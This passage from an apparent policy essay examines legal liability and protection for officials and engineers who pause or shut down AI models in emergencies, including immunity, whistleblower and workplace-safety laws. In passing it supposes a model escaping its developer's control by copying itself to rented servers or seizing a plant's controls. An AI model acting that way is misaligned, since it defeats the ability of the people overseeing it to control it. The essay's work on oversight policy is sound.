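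White is right that trusting subordinates is no excuse for failing to check on them, but he is a little unfair to the inquiry, which also held that commanders bore moral responsibility for what happened under them. In 2024 the Australian government withdrew medals from some of those commanders. White also doesn't say how much checking is enough. O'Neill adds that, in practice, a commander who restricts subordinates' freedom may harm his own career by looking "risk averse".

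Command responsibility concerns war crimes and other atrocities, so it would not make a minister criminally liable for a needless shutdown. Even for atrocities, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court sets a more lenient standard for civilian superiors than for commanders. Civilian superiors are liable only if they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

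Governments and companies could still adopt the duty behind the doctrine. Corn (2015), in *Contemplating the true nature of the notion of "responsibility" in responsible command*, argues that commanders must prepare subordinates to act lawfully as well as effectively. Likewise, a minister who signs a statement of intent should find out whether any legal power supports it, have the duty officer practise using it, and read the exercise reports.

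### Three ways to go wrong

Suppose the minister's statement had clearly told the officer to call the company first, to request a pause of no more than four hours and to leave hospitals connected. He called no one before asking the provider to cut the company off for a day, and the provider did. He should answer for ignoring those limits. The minister should answer for choosing him and for his training, so if he had never taken part in an exercise, she and her department would share the blame.

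The statement the engineer actually has is vague, so she might reasonably decide that containing the model meant cutting off customers. She would still have to explain her reasoning and show that she had looked for a narrower step. But if other competent engineers would have read the statement as she did, any penalty should fall on the chief executive who signed it and on whoever was responsible for testing it.

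The third possibility is that the intent was reckless. A chief executive might tell engineers to ignore any alert during a product launch unless they were certain it was genuine. He and any board members who had approved the instruction would be mainly responsible for the result. An engineer who obeyed would be less responsible, but still partly to blame if the danger was obvious. An engineer who disobeyed and paused the model would probably deserve praise, but she would need legal protection because she could not say that she had acted on his intent.

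### Protection for officials

Qualified immunity protects American officials from paying damages for violating someone's constitutional or certain other federal rights, unless the right was so clearly established that a reasonable person would have known about it (*Harlow v. Fitzgerald*, 1982). A duty officer would often be protected, since courts have said so little about AI shutdowns. But the immunity does not stop a court from ordering him to reverse the shutdown, or his employer from dismissing him. Company engineers usually can't rely on it. In 1997, the Supreme Court refused it to guards at a privately run prison.

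For ordinary wrongs such as negligence, an injured person must generally sue the United States instead of the federal employee. The government can then invoke the discretionary-function exception, which bars claims over policy judgements even when an official abused his discretion. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the exception does not apply when a rule prescribes exactly what the employee must do. The government would therefore find it easier to defend against a claim over an officer who weighed harm to hospitals against the risk of an AI escaping than over one who ignored a fixed trigger. A hospital harmed by the first officer's decision may receive no compensation.

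Some emergency statutes protect people who act in good faith. India's Disaster Management Act 2005 bars lawsuits and prosecutions over such acts against both the government and its officers. Canada's Emergencies Act protects individual officials from damages but leaves the state liable. It also requires the government to offer reasonable compensation to people harmed by emergency measures. The Canadian version is better because officials can act without risking their own money, and people harmed can seek compensation without proving that an official was careless.

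The AI Kill Switch Act before the U.S. House of Representatives has neither an immunity clause nor a compensation clause. It mentions good faith only as one factor in setting a company's penalty for breaking the rules. A company that shut down a model on a mistaken order would apparently bear its own losses.

All these protections apply only if the official had some connection to a lawful power. An official with no such connection would have to hope for an Indemnity Act.

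### Protection for company staff

An engineer's best financial protection is her employer. California's labor code requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct result of their work. This includes losses from obeying an unlawful instruction, unless the employee believed at the time that it was unlawful. An engineer who cut off a customer on the basis of her chief executive's statement would have a strong claim, but one who knowingly logged in to another company's server would not. Reimbursement also cannot protect her from a prison sentence.

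Employers can protect officials more by paying damages for them than legal immunity does. Schwartz's *Police Indemnification* (2014) found that American police officers personally paid about 0.02% of the money plaintiffs won in civil rights cases against the police.

Indemnity does not help an engineer who fears losing her job. Aviation regulators have tried to reduce that fear through a principle called "just culture", under which staff are not punished for honest mistakes consistent with their experience and training, but are punished for gross negligence and deliberate violations. An American pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

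After Denmark made reports of mistakes confidential and free from punishment in 2001, the number from its air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The controllers had presumably already been making most of those mistakes. An AI company that did the same might hear about many more dismissed alerts and needless pauses, which would make it look much less safe than its rivals.

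### Reporting a danger and stopping a system

The new AI whistleblower laws protect people who report a danger. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes the on-call engineer. To be protected, she must have reasonable cause to believe that her employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, and includes the risk from models that evade their developer's control.

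She may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, her superiors, or a colleague covered by the law with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A call to an American government duty desk would therefore count, but one to the cloud provider's night manager would not. If she paused the model and then reported it, her employer could not punish her for the report, but it could still try to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it had dismissed her for the pause.

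The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues, has a lower threshold. It would cover a failure to respond appropriately to any "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would protect employees who report such a failure to regulators, Congress or a colleague with authority to "terminate the misconduct", but would not protect them for terminating it themselves.

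*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls this the strongest of the federal proposals and reports that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants the Act to protect people who go public when a danger is imminent and serious. That would help an engineer whose managers ignored her, but it would still protect only disclosure.

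New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so engineers rely on the state's general labor law. That law also protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that she reasonably believes is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She could refuse to launch a run, but stopping one that her colleagues had launched goes further than refusing to take part. The European Union's AI Act extends the general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act, but it protects only reporting.

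Older workplace safety laws come much closer to covering a shutdown. Article 8 of the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 89/391/EEC* (1989) applies when workers face serious and imminent danger to their own safety "and/or that of other persons" and cannot contact their immediate superior. Employers must ensure that these workers can take appropriate steps, given their knowledge and the technical means they have. The workers must not suffer for doing so unless they were careless or negligent. The article describes the engineer's situation almost exactly, although its drafters were thinking of factories and building sites.

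Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 similarly bars employers from dismissing an employee for taking appropriate steps to protect people from a danger they reasonably believe to be serious and imminent. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held in 1999 that the people protected can include members of the public. A false alarm would not defeat the engineer's claim if her belief was reasonable, and she could argue that a 30% chance of grave harm is itself a serious danger.

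American offshore drilling rules are more explicit. As FindLaw reproduces them, companies must give all personnel the authority to stop work "without fear of reprisal" when there is an imminent risk of death, serious physical harm or significant environmental damage. American pilots have wider authority still. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot in command may break any flight rule to the extent needed to deal with it, and must send the regulator a written report if asked.

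Safety laws of this kind mainly concern physical danger. If a model had taken over a chemical plant's controls, the engineer could probably rely on the British rule. If it had only copied itself to some rented servers, she would have to argue that this put people in serious and imminent danger, and a tribunal might well disagree. Legislators could fix this by adding a clause to an AI bill to protect an employee who reasonably and temporarily stops a system under her employer's control.

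### Protection with conditions

The carelessness objection is serious, because people who face no consequences for their mistakes may make more of them. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Frakes and Gruber (2019) compared American military patients who could sue over negligent hospital care with those who could not. Hospitals seemed to spend about 5% less on the patients who could not sue, with no measurable harm to their health. However, Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found that laws limiting drivers' liability for accidents led to more traffic deaths. The results may differ partly because doctors, unlike most drivers, keep records that colleagues can check.

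A legislature or company could therefore protect people who stop an AI system on these terms:

- The action lasts no more than a few hours unless a superior renews it.
- The person records the evidence, the estimated probability and the reasons at once, before knowing whether the alert was genuine.
- A superior confirms or reverses the action as soon as one can be reached.
- Independent investigators review every use of the power, including those that seem to have gone well.
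- The government or company that took the action compensates outsiders who suffered a loss.

Conditional immunity gives people a reason to be careful that unconditional immunity does not. Suppose a five-minute call to the company would expose half of all false alarms and would never lead the officer to dismiss a genuine alert. Out of 100 alerts like the one in the test case, an officer who always acted without calling would cause 70 needless shutdowns, and one who called first would cause 35. An officer who knew that skipping the call would lose him his protection would have a personal reason to make it.

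Protection should cover honest errors of judgement, including a needless shutdown. It should not cover an officer who invented evidence, hid what he did or acted to hurt a company he disliked. Nor should it cover the minister who signed the intent, who would have little reason to be careful about what he signed if he knew the officer and the taxpayer would bear all the consequences.

If a department must pay compensation for each needless outage, the organization bears the cost of carelessness instead of the individual official, and it will want better training and narrower orders. It may also press its officers to wait, so the department should pay only a modest share and a central fund should cover the rest. An AI company whose faulty monitoring caused the alarm should receive less compensation, but its customers should still recover their losses in full.

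Nobody yet has the job of conducting the independent review. U.S. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would create both an AI Risk Board, to develop tests and best practices, and a voluntary system for tracking incidents. The board's listed duties do not include reviewing particular shutdowns. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to report to Congress on each order, but these reports would not be independent because the Secretary decides whether to issue the orders.

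Investigators also need honest answers from people who fear the findings. Kuipers and Brändström point out in *Accountability and Blame Avoidance After Crises* that even an investigation meant purely for learning leaves somebody accused, and that a finding of human error may encourage lawsuits. American air-accident investigations are partly protected from this problem because litigants cannot use the official reports as evidence in a claim for damages. An AI review body could have the same rule while leaving the original logs available to courts. The hospital could still use the logs to prove its case, and the engineer could explain her mistake to investigators without their report becoming evidence against her.

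The engineer in the test case should answer to her company for how she applied the statement, and the chief executive should answer to the board for how vague it was. If the engineer stopped the company's own runs, British workplace safety law might protect her, but California's AI law would protect her only for making a report. The duty officer could easily account for asking the provider to help, but if he issued a sham order, neither he nor the minister should expect a good-faith clause to excuse it.
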